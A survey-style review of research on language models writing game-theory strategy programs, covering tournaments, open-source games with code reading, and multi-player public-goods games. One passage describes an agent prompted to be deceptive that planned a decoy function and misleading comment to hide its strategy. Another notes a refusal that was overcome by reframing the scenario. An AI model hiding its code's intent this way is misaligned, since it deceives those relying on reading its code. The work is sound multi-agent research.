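The field suited Tit-for-Tat, however. Entrants knew the result of the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled Tit-for-Tat or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, Tit-for-Tat dropped out of the top 16, and most of the leaders had been trained by computer. Rapoport and colleagues also calculated that Tit-for-Tat would have won the first tournament only 11% of the time if it had consisted of three groups and a final. A good tournament score therefore may not carry over to other opponents or rules,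 and this also applies to programs written by language models.

### Strategies from two models of 2024

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, held tournaments of this kind with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024 and now several generations old. Each model described strategies in words, and GPT-4o turned all of them into Python. The prompt asked for one of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and came in three styles:

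- **Default** explains the game and asks for a strategy.
- **Refine** adds a step in which the model criticises its strategy and rewrites it.
- **Prose** describes a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and avoids the language of game theory. The model then adapts its plan to the actual game.

There were 450 strategies, 25 for each combination of model, style and attitude. Each tournament involved the 75 strategies from one model and one style, and matches lasted 1,000 rounds. Programs by GPT-4o and Claude never played each other, so the results don't show how strategies from different models interact.

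These are the cooperation rates and average points per round under the default prompt:

| Player | Opponent | GPT-4o: cooperates | GPT-4o: earns | Claude: cooperates | Claude: earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 100% | 3.00 | 99% | 2.99 |
| Cooperative | Aggressive | 37% | 1.55 | 16% | 1.41 |
| Neutral | Aggressive | 42% | 1.55 | 17% | 1.47 |
| Aggressive | Cooperative | 26% | 2.09 | 15% | 1.42 |
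| Aggressive | Neutral | 28% | 2.26 | 18% | 1.44 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 30% | 1.81 | 21% | 1.56 |

Cooperative programs almost always cooperate with each other, and neutral programs behave nearly the same way. Most programs of both kinds start by cooperating and then follow something close to Tit-for-Tat. Coordination is much easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Cat & Dog, because two independently written programs that both start by cooperating need no further convention.

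Aggressive programs usually start by defecting, and their opponents retaliate. GPT-4o's aggressive programs earn 2.09 against a cooperative program, which earns 1.55, but a cooperative program in their place would have earned 3.00. Claude's aggressive programs gain no advantage over their opponents, as both sides defect most of the time and earn about 1.4.

Refinement made aggressive programs more successful, mainly by making them less aggressive. With GPT-4o, the refined programs earned 2.57 against cooperative programs, which earned 2.53. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous because it narrows the gap that discourages people from choosing aggression. But the cooperative programs' payoff rose by almost a point, so the refined programs also did much less harm.

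### Against programs written by people

Willis and colleagues also entered the three attitudes in a tournament with 11 well-known strategies written by people, including Tit-for-Tat and a random player. For each match, they represented an attitude with a program drawn at random from its 25. They repeated the tournament 200 times.

The cooperative and neutral entries did well for both models, and the aggressive ones did badly. Refinement clearly improved GPT-4o's aggressive entry. Scores varied more than those of most human-written programs, partly because the quality of the 25 programs behind each entry varied. This shows that the cooperative programs can handle opponents other than generated programs, though these 11 opponents are standard strategies that were very probably described in the models' training data.

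### When one move in ten goes wrong

In a second set of matches, each player's move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Such errors, known as noise, are a serious problem for Tit-for-Tat. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and the first retaliates in the round after that. They keep taking turns defecting until another error occurs, which may restore cooperation or leave both defecting.

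*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that, in the long run, two Tit-for-Tat players with errors do no better than two random players. With these payoffs, each player would average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points per round. Two programs that always try to cooperate would average 2.89 with 10% noise because they ignore the errors, but any opponent could exploit them.

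The table gives the average points per round without noise and then with it. The last column is what the aggressive player earns.

| Model and prompt | Two cooperative programs | Two aggressive programs | Aggressive against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 / 2.62 | 1.81 / 1.52 | 2.09 / 2.17 |
| GPT-4o, refine | 2.99 / 2.61 | 2.20 / 2.18 | 2.57 / 2.47 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 2.82 / 2.74 | 1.65 / 1.93 | 2.29 / 2.53 |
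| Claude, default | 2.99 / 2.07 | 1.56 / 1.51 | 1.42 / 1.45 |
| Claude, refine | 2.86 / 2.05 | 1.87 / 1.95 | 2.18 / 2.02 |
| Claude, prose | 2.64 / 2.51 | 1.64 / 2.19 | 2.24 / 2.42 |

Without noise, the two models' cooperative programs looked equally good. With noise, under the default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative pairs drop to 2.62, still well above the Tit-for-Tat level of 2.25, so their programs must be somewhat more forgiving than Tit-for-Tat. Claude's drop to 2.07, below that level, so an accidental defection does even more lasting damage than between two Tit-for-Tat players.

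The prose prompt largely solves Claude's problem, raising the score with noise to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that a realistic scenario makes it easier for the model to treat a defection as a possible accident. But Claude's three attitudes become hard to tell apart under this prompt. Some aggressive pairs earn more with noise than without it, probably because accidental cooperation can end a long run of mutual defection.

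### Which attitude takes over

If people copy whatever earns the most, a population of programs will change over time. Willis and colleagues simulate this with a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. They start with 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes, and repeat these steps:

1. Every player plays a match against every other, using a program drawn at random from its attitude's 25 each time. The player's fitness is its total payoff.
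2. The simulation picks one player to copy. A player with twice the fitness is twice as likely to be picked.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, regardless of fitness.
4. The process stops when all 12 players have the same attitude. An attitude that has died out can't return.

If all attitudes earned the same, luck alone would decide which one took over, and each attitude's chance would equal its share of the starting population. This is the baseline for judging the results.

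In a population with four players of each attitude, using GPT-4o's default programs without noise, an aggressive player's average head-to-head payoffs over 11 matches add up to 22.8 points per round, compared with 27.2 for a cooperative player and 27.1 for a neutral one. Aggressive players make up 33% of the population, but these payoffs give them only a 30% chance of supplying the next copy. This small disadvantage recurs at every step, and aggression took over in 14% of simulation runs.

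The table shows how often aggression took over, from 100 runs in each case:

| Model and prompt | 4 aggressive of 12 | Same, with noise | 8 aggressive of 12 | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (luck alone) | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
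| Claude, refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude, prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

In balanced populations without noise, cooperative programs took over in 38% to 53% of runs and neutral ones in 33% to 49%. The two types play so similarly that chance mostly determines which one takes over.

With GPT-4o's default programs, every attitude scores almost exactly the same total, about 21.4 points, when eight of the 12 players are aggressive, which fits the 66% result. An aggressive program scores 1.81 against another aggressive one, while a cooperative program scores only 1.55, but the few cooperative and neutral players make up the difference in matches among themselves. With a larger aggressive majority, aggressive players would have the advantage. Claude's default programs also do best against aggressive opponents by being aggressive, but they gain so little from it that a minority of four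 cooperative and neutral players still scores higher.

Noise makes aggressive takeovers more common in every case but one. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression, since the opponent can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation, that noise weakens the advantage of cooperation. Even with noise, aggressive programs never earn more than cooperative ones against the same type of opponent, but the gap shrinks, so luck matters more and the results move towards the baseline. For Claude's refined programs with noise, the three attitudes' totals in a balanced population are 22.4, 22.6 and 23.3, so close that a 37% takeover rate is about what chance would produce.

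### The same tournaments with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 Moran runs per case. Under the default prompt, cooperative pairs again earned about 3 points per round. In balanced populations without noise, aggressive strategies took over the population in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other models.

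The aggressive programs differed far more. Those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cooperated with each other and earned exactly 1 point per round. Those by Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated with cooperative opponents in 63% of rounds, so what counts as "aggressive" evidently varies by model.

Noise raised the rate of aggressive takeovers in balanced populations for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. Most results with noise were again near or below the baseline. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the prose prompt, a population with eight aggressive players became fully aggressive in 77% of runs, which is too far above the 67% baseline to be luck, so aggression had an advantage in this case.

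Zúñiga Bolívar finds that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only one or two models per company and the two Google models differ greatly. All 500 runs also reuse the same 75 programs for each model and prompt, which are only a sample of what the model might write.

### A game the models already know

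The Prisoner's Dilemma is among the most studied games, and the literature often recommends playing Tit-for-Tat. Willis and colleagues observed that the models used familiar strategies from game theory even when the prose prompt disguised the game. They suggest that training on human values may explain why neutral programs are so cooperative, but a model that only repeated the textbook answer would produce the same programs.

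Cooperation also depends on the setting. *CoopEval* reports that recent text agents consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, where retaliation is impossible and standard game theory recommends defecting.

One way to separate recall from reasoning is to change a game's payoffs so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with 12 open-weight models as text agents. In one bargaining game, a player could accept an offered share of 100 points or refuse it and receive 40. Only the one model trained to reason learned to refuse offers below 40 and accept those above. Bin Tareaf also built a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff. Researchers could use the same test on generated programs. A program that still punished defections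 by copying them would be using a familiar strategy without adapting it to the new payoffs.

For the 2025 results, Willis and colleagues fixed bugs by hand when the intended behavior was clear and otherwise replaced the strategy. This makes sense for studying strategic ideas, but it hides mistakes that a user would face in practice. In their later study of larger groups, they left faulty strategic logic in place. GPT-4o wrote all the code for the 2025 results, so Claude's poor results with noise could come partly from the translation into code.

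The attitudes came from the prompt, so the tournaments show how well a model carries out a request to be aggressive, not how often it would choose aggression. The neutral prompt comes closest to testing the model's own inclination. Claude often refused a request for aggression when it meant writing a strategy for hiding findings from a fellow scientist, but complied once the researchers moved the scenario to commercial engineering. None of the prompt styles simply set the highest possible score as the goal, which is probably what many users would want. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a prompt with an explicit objective, but its programs can also read their opponents' code.

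## Programs that can read each other's source code

In the tournaments so far, a program could learn about its opponent only by playing against it. In an open-source game, each program also receives the opponent's source code as an input. It can then choose to cooperate only if the opponent's code will cooperate back. This makes cooperation possible even in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither player can retaliate later.

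### A program that cooperates only with its own copy

A computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses this fact to make cooperation stable in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both copies find a match and cooperate, so each player earns 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, the comparison fails and the opponent's program defects, so the player who switched earns at most 1 point and cannot get the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator. Neither player can gain by switching alone, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

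The same method can stabilise less attractive outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that players can reach almost any combination of average payoffs in a program equilibrium, as long as nobody gets less than the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1 point. Suppose both players submit a program that always cooperates as player 1 and cooperates half the time as player 2, but defects if the other player's code is different. Player 1 then averages 1.5 points and player 2 averages 4. Player 1 has no reason to switch, since any other program would earn them at most 1 point.

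Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Reading source code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

### From exact copies to FairBot

Requiring an exact copy is too strict for programs that different people or models write. In an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, although comments don't affect what a program does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, warn that a population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against each other. In the terms used for common-interest games, the rule earns 3 points in self-play and 1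 point in cross-play.

A program could instead run the opponent's code to predict its move. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and the process never ends.

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues analyse, cooperates if it can prove from the opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The opponent's code can look completely different or be in another programming language. FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because a reliable proof system can't prove that a defector will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that they find the proof they need. Roughly, it is provable that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both cooperate, and the theorem shows that this is enough for such a proof to exist.

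FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 points when defecting would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. When Critch and colleagues described this match to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that both programs would defect. Two copies of a program defect against each other if it cooperates by default and defects only when it can prove that its opponent will defect, because a prediction of defection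 can also be self-fulfilling. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized the theory in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

These programs reward opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, but most code isn't written to make that easy. Searching through every possible proof is also far too slow, although Critch and colleagues point out that a program could try promising proofs first. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly.

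### Can language models predict what a program will do?

A language model can read code without proving anything about it, much as a human programmer does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* measures this ability with a test called SPARC, which contains 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from the Axelrod library, a public collection of Python programs. The model has to predict whether each program will cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to get the correct answers.

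A name like "TitForTat" reveals much of the answer, so the test also has two harder versions. The masked version removes all comments and replaces the strategies' names with meaningless ones. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of variables and functions, leaving little besides the program's structure.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
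| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models, all now several generations old, scored only a few points lower without the names, so they can't have relied mainly on them. They may still have recognised the structure of well-known strategies, since the library is public. Reasoning step by step roughly doubled Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code, which suggests it had to trace the program's moves to get the answer.

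Models did worse on the 85 programs that make random choices, perhaps partly because some questions about them have no certain answer. A program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round will cooperate in all ten rounds about 35% of the time, so a model can analyze the program correctly and still get the label wrong.

The question is also narrower than the one a player would need to answer. Tit-for-Tat and a program that always cooperates both count as cooperative here, but only Tit-for-Tat responds to defection by defecting. And in SPARC a language model reads the code, whereas in an open-source game the program has to read its opponent's code without a model's help, using tools such as text search.

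### Ten rounds of reading and rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then let pairs of code agents respond to each other over ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, both agents submit a program and the programs play a ten-round game. Before writing its next program, each model sees the opponent's previous program and the results so far. When the new program runs, it also receives the opponent's current code, which it can inspect during play.

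Kimi K2, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote all the programs. As in Willis and colleagues' tournaments, it first described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. The prompts asked for one of three attitudes:

- **Payoff-maximising** agents try to get the highest score and defend it.
- **Cooperative** agents want a high score too, but without deceiving or harming the opponent. They may defend themselves.
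- **Deceptive** agents may mislead the opponent whenever this helps their score, including through how their code looks.

The agents played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, with ten runs for each pairing of attitudes. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid whose edges wrap around. The grid always holds one red coin and one blue coin, and a new coin appears whenever a player collects one. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

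If both players take only coins of their own colour, every coin adds 1 point to their combined score. Each coin of the wrong colour subtracts 1 point. If both players just take the nearest coin, about half will be the wrong colour, and their combined score will average zero.

Agents of all three attitudes generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. Payoff-maximising agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing. Payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones to an extent that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as moderate. Deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents, even though their prompt encouraged them to mislead.

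### How much the programs use the opponent's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measure whether a program actually uses its opponent's code by marking the input that contains the code and tracing where that information goes. For example, the program may store part of the code in a variable, pass it to a function, or use it in an "if" statement. The more the program does with the information, the higher its score.

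In both games, the score is highest in the first meta-round and then falls sharply. In the first round, the model has not yet seen the opponent's code, so only its program can react to that code. From the second round on, the model itself can read the opponent's previous program and write a response into its new one. It evidently did so, since GPT-4o, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used to evaluate the programs, judged that only 9.9% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

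By the later rounds, the agents were playing something closer to an ordinary repeated game in which both sides publish their old strategies. The programs reacted mainly to the moves they saw and relied little on promises to cooperate only with a certain kind of code.

The score also counts pointless uses of the code. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent noted that its opponent's program inspected the other player's code, but only to check whether that code accounted for the grid's wrapped edges. This check doesn't show whether that player will take the wrong coins.

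In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with programs whose code was similar to their own, a looser version of Tennenholtz's rule. Pairs of independently written programs played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the prompt also suggested starting cooperatively and using a strategy such as Tit-for-Tat if the code comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would cooperate every time, so the result doesn't show that comparing code helped. A better test would include opponents that defect even though their code looks similar.

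### Simple programs and hidden plans

The programs became more complicated over time in the Coin Game and simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured complexity in two standard ways. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, so each additional "if" raises it. Halstead effort uses the operations and values in a program to estimate how hard it is to understand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents dropped their code for analysing opponents and settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat. In the Coin Game, they kept adding rules for predicting movements and choosing coins.

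The judge, GPT-4o, also classified what each program was meant to do. Cooperative agents mostly defended themselves and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints more than rarely. However, the judge saw the agent's written plan as well as its code, while the opponent saw only the code. The judge could therefore label a program a feint because of its plan, even if the code could not mislead the opponent.

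In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent faced an opponent that moved predictably towards a nearby coin. The agent planned to write a program that would try each possible move, predict the opponent's reply, and choose the move with the best result. To hide this, the program would include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule for chasing coins, along with a misleading comment.

The submitted program has neither the decoy nor the comment, and it doesn't hide its search through possible moves. It also appears to mix up the coins' colours when predicting where the opponent will go. The model had planned to deceive its opponent, but much of that plan is missing from the code.

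### Which attitude takes over

To find out which attitude would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, which resembles the Moran process but assumes a population so large that luck plays no role. Let xᵢ be the share of the population with attitude i, and let Aᵢⱼ be the average payoff of attitude i against attitude j. Each share then changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

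Here (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of attitude i against the current population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff of the whole population. An attitude spreads if its payoff is above the population average and declines if it is below.

Take a population that plays ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas and contains only Tit-for-Tat players and players who always defect. These are the average points per round:

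| Player | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always defects | 1.4 | 1 |

If half the population plays Tit-for-Tat, those players average 1.95 points and the defectors 1.2. The population average is 1.575, so the share of Tit-for-Tat grows at a rate of 0.5 × (1.95 − 1.575), or about 0.19. But if fewer than about 6% play Tit-for-Tat, they meet each other too rarely and die out. So a population made up entirely of either type is stable against a few newcomers of the other.

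Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner similarly found that all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations of the generated programs are both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents replace both the cooperative and the deceptive ones.

Deception can be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if everyone earns little, because an attitude is stable if its members earn more with each other than any newcomer would earn against them. The stranger result is that agents told simply to maximise their payoff don't also form a stable population. One possible reason is that all three attitudes often led to similar programs, so small differences in payoff decided which population counted as stable. With ten runs per pairing and only one model, some of those differences could be due to chance.

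### Why the two games have different winners

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation is more successful in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Coin Game because Tit-for-Tat is easy to write, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. Tit-for-Tat is also common in the models' training data, and the Coin Game has no equally famous program.

Retaliation is also harder in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program only has to check whether the opponent's last move was "D", and can punish a defection immediately. In the Coin Game, it has to work out from the players' positions who took which coin, then reach a coin of the opponent's colour before the opponent does. A player might also take the opponent's coin by accident on the way to its own. If punishment is slow and unreliable, cooperative agents are less protected, and taking every coin within reach becomes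 more attractive.

The quality of the programs may matter too. A program that finds short routes and predicts the opponent's movements will collect more coins whether or not it is cooperative, whereas almost any program can play Tit-for-Tat competently. Since the only goal in the payoff-maximising prompt is a high score, it may simply have produced programs that play better.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every program a function that reports who collected each coin. Retaliating would then be nearly as simple as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If cooperative agents still died out, the difficulty of detecting defections couldn't be the main cause.

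### When a model reads the strategies during play

The generated programs made little use of the opponent's code during play, perhaps because they had no good way to interpret it. Glass avoids this problem by replacing the programs with strategies in plain English. In each round, one player can share an endowment equally with another or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and decides whether the first player's strategy implies sharing or keeping. The recipient can't retaliate, so a player can only get others to share with it through the text of its own strategy.

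Mirror, which shares only with players who would share with it, was the most successful of nine strategies. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that never shares came last. Two copies of Mirror face the same circularity as two FairBots, since sharing and refusing are both consistent with the rule. Claude resolved this in favour of sharing.

Several features of the game favour this result. Glass assumes that each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so with an endowment of 60, the recipient gains about five times as much from sharing as the other player loses. Only one of the nine strategies is purely selfish, and most of the others reward some form of cooperation. Still, the game shows that players can benefit from openly conditional strategies when something can understand the conditions.

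Duclaux and colleagues vary how much programs know about each other. In their model, each program receives probabilities for which opponent it is facing. These can identify the opponent exactly, narrow it down to a group, or reveal nothing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information led to more cooperation under replicator dynamics. But the programs in their model respond to what they learn about the opponent, and most of Kimi K2's later programs did this very little.

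### Rewriting a program to suit its partner

Access to source code can also solve the coordination problems of common-interest games. If a partner's program always picks the left lever, a model that reads it can simply write a program that picks left. Lin, Zhu and colleagues, in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, turn this into a method called programmatic iterated best response. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given partner. While one agent's program stays fixed, OpenAI's o4-mini improves the other's:

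1. The model reads the partner's code and writes a program to go with it.
2. A script runs the program and returns any error messages.
3. The two programs play several games, and the model receives a record of the moves and rewards.
4. The method uses this feedback to revise the instructions to the model, which then writes a better version.

After a set number of revisions, the agents swap roles. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined reward. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) uses a similar loop in competitive games, including repeated rock-paper-scissors and a small version of poker.

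Lin and colleagues first tested the method on three games in which both players choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. In the simplest game, matching on actions 0, 1 and 2 pays 2, 1 and 3 points, and a mismatch pays nothing. The other two, the Climbing Game and the Penalty Game, punish some mistakes. These are the payoffs in the Climbing Game:

| Player 1 / Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
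|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| 1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Players who always choose their best response can miss the highest payoff in this game. Suppose both start with action 2, for a payoff of 5. Player 2's best response is to switch to action 1, which raises the payoff to 6. Player 1's best response is then to switch to action 1 too, which raises it to 7. Neither player can improve on this alone, so they never reach the payoff of 11 they would get if both chose action 0.

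The generated programs avoided this trap and reached the best possible payoff immediately, probably because the model identified the best outcome in the payoff table and chose it from the start. If so, neither the loop nor the partner's code contributed much to the success, because two programs with no information about each other could have made the same choice.

The Penalty Game is a better test of whether reading code helps, because it has two equally good solutions. The number p is negative:

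| Player 1 / Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | p |

As in Cat & Dog, strangers can't tell which good solution the other will choose. If each picks action 0 or 2 at random, they earn 10 points half the time and p otherwise, for an average of 5 + p/2. If p is below −6, they would score higher with action 1, which earns 2. A model that can read its partner's program doesn't have to guess, and the agents reached 10 points each after a single update.

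The final programs for the Climbing Game also contain messages. Both programs always play action 0, and one includes a comment with a request for the partner to keep doing the same. The partner's program never receives this comment as input, but the model reads it when next revising that program. Such comments are harmless when both players have the same goal. In a social dilemma, a player could use comments to make false promises, so a model would have to check them against what the code does.

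### Foraging together on a grid

Lin and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Level-Based Foraging, in which two players collect food on a 5 × 5 grid. In the original game, each player and each piece of food has a level, and players can collect the food only if their combined levels at least equal the food's. Lin and colleagues set the food's level so that both players must always stand next to it and collect it at the same time, and added a penalty for taking too long.

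The results were much less stable than in the matrix games. Some individual games came close to the best score of about 0.554, but the average rose and fell from one revision to the next and dropped towards the end. Some versions crashed and received no score. The method kept the programs from the 16th step because they had the highest average, but choosing the best of many noisy averages tends to overstate the result.

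Coordination was probably unreliable because both final programs pick their targets at random. On each turn, each program rates the food by its level, its distance and whether the partner seems to be heading for it, and is more likely to pick food with a higher rating. The two players can therefore choose different targets on the same turn, or switch targets while walking. A comment in one program describes randomness as a way to avoid getting stuck, but the model had read the partner's code and could have written a shared rule for choosing targets, such as "go to the food with the shortest combined distance", which would have made randomness unnecessary for that choice.

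Lin and colleagues compare these scores only with the best achievable result. They did not run the same loop with the partner's code hidden. In that case the model would still have seen the records of play, and in the matrix games these alone would reveal what the partner does.

The method also can't produce the kind of cooperation Tennenholtz described. The model reads the partner's code while writing its own program, but the finished program doesn't receive that code during play. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to any such program is to defect, so the loop would end with both players defecting. To make cooperation stable, the programs themselves would have to check each other's code, as FairBot does.

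## Public goods and shared stocks in groups of up to 256 programs

A program that retaliates in the Prisoner's Dilemma hurts only the opponent that defected, but in a larger group, a program that stops contributing to a public good also hurts the programs that kept contributing. To test whether programs would still cooperate in larger groups, Willis and colleagues followed their two-player tournaments with three games for groups of 4 to 256 programs. Cooperation held up fairly well in groups of four but collapsed in groups of 64.

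### The three games with four players

In every round, each player either cooperates or defects. The players know that each game lasts 20 rounds. Below, n is the number of players, c is the number who cooperate, and d is 1 for a player who defects and 0 for one who cooperates.

Willis and colleagues score a group by its welfare efficiency:

efficiency = (W − W_min) / (W_max − W_min)

W is the group's total reward, and W_min and W_max are the lowest and highest totals the game allows. A group scores 0% at the lowest total and 100% at the highest.

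In the public goods game, each contribution doubles in value and everyone shares the proceeds:

payoff = 2c / n + d

If one of four players doesn't contribute and the others do, that player gets 2.5 instead of 2, and the others get 1.5 each. With n players and c contributors, the group's total is n + c, so efficiency is the share of players who contribute.

The collective risk dilemma is a threshold game. A disaster strikes unless at least half of the group pays to prevent it:

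payoff = 2 + d if c ≥ n/2, and d otherwise

| Contributors out of 4 | Each contributor earns | Each other player earns | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 | 71% |

The best outcome needs exactly two contributors. A third or fourth contribution is wasted, and so is a single one.

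The third game is a common-pool resource. The stock S starts at its maximum of 4n, which is 16 for four players. A restrained player takes S/2n and a heavy user takes twice as much:

payoff = (S / 2n) × (1 + d)

If R units remain after everyone has taken their share, the stock in the next round is R + 2R(1 − R/4n), up to the maximum.

| Heavy users out of 4 | Taken in round 1 | Left over | Stock in round 2 |
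|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Four restrained players can take 8 units per round for the whole game, or 160 in total. Four heavy users take 16 units in the first round, which destroys the stock and leaves them nothing after that. Partial damage also lasts. If two players take heavily just once, the stock recovers only to about 15.2 after four rounds of full restraint.

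The last round is an exception because there is no future stock to protect. Four players who start it with a full stock get a total of 16 units if they take heavily and 8 if they hold back, so "defecting" is best for everyone in that round.

### How the 9,216 programs came about

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all small, inexpensive models, wrote the programs at low reasoning effort. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs for each combination of the three models, three games and two attitudes, for a total of 9,216.

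The prompt expressed either a collective or a selfish attitude, using one of four words for each. The collective words were "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and the selfish words were "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish". The prompt did not define these words. It described the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems, with no shared norms or coordination arranged in advance.

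Few of the programs are as simple as "always contribute" or "never contribute". Willis and colleagues print the most typical public-goods program for each model and attitude, and all six respond to what the others do. GPT-5.4 Mini's collective program contributes in the first round, and after that only if at least half of the group, itself included, contributed in the previous round. If everyone uses this program, contributions can't recover after falling below half, because no copy contributes again until at least half of the group has.

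Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish program defects in the first two rounds and the last. In the other rounds, it contributes only if at least two opponents contributed in the previous round, with a probability that rises with the number who did. The probability is 50% when all three opponents in a group of four contributed, and 97% when all 63 did in a group of 64. A group of copies of this program never contributes, because each copy contributes only after at least two others have.

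### Testing each program against every possible history

Willis and colleagues computed a "behavioural fingerprint" for each program so that they could compare the programs' behaviour without relying on the models' descriptions of them. They placed each program in a seven-round game with three opponents and recorded how often it cooperated after every sequence of moves it could observe.

With three opponents, the number of cooperators observed in a round can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. There is one possible history before the first round (the empty one), 4 before the second, 16 before the third, and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh. Each fingerprint is therefore a list of 5,461 cooperation rates, one for each history.

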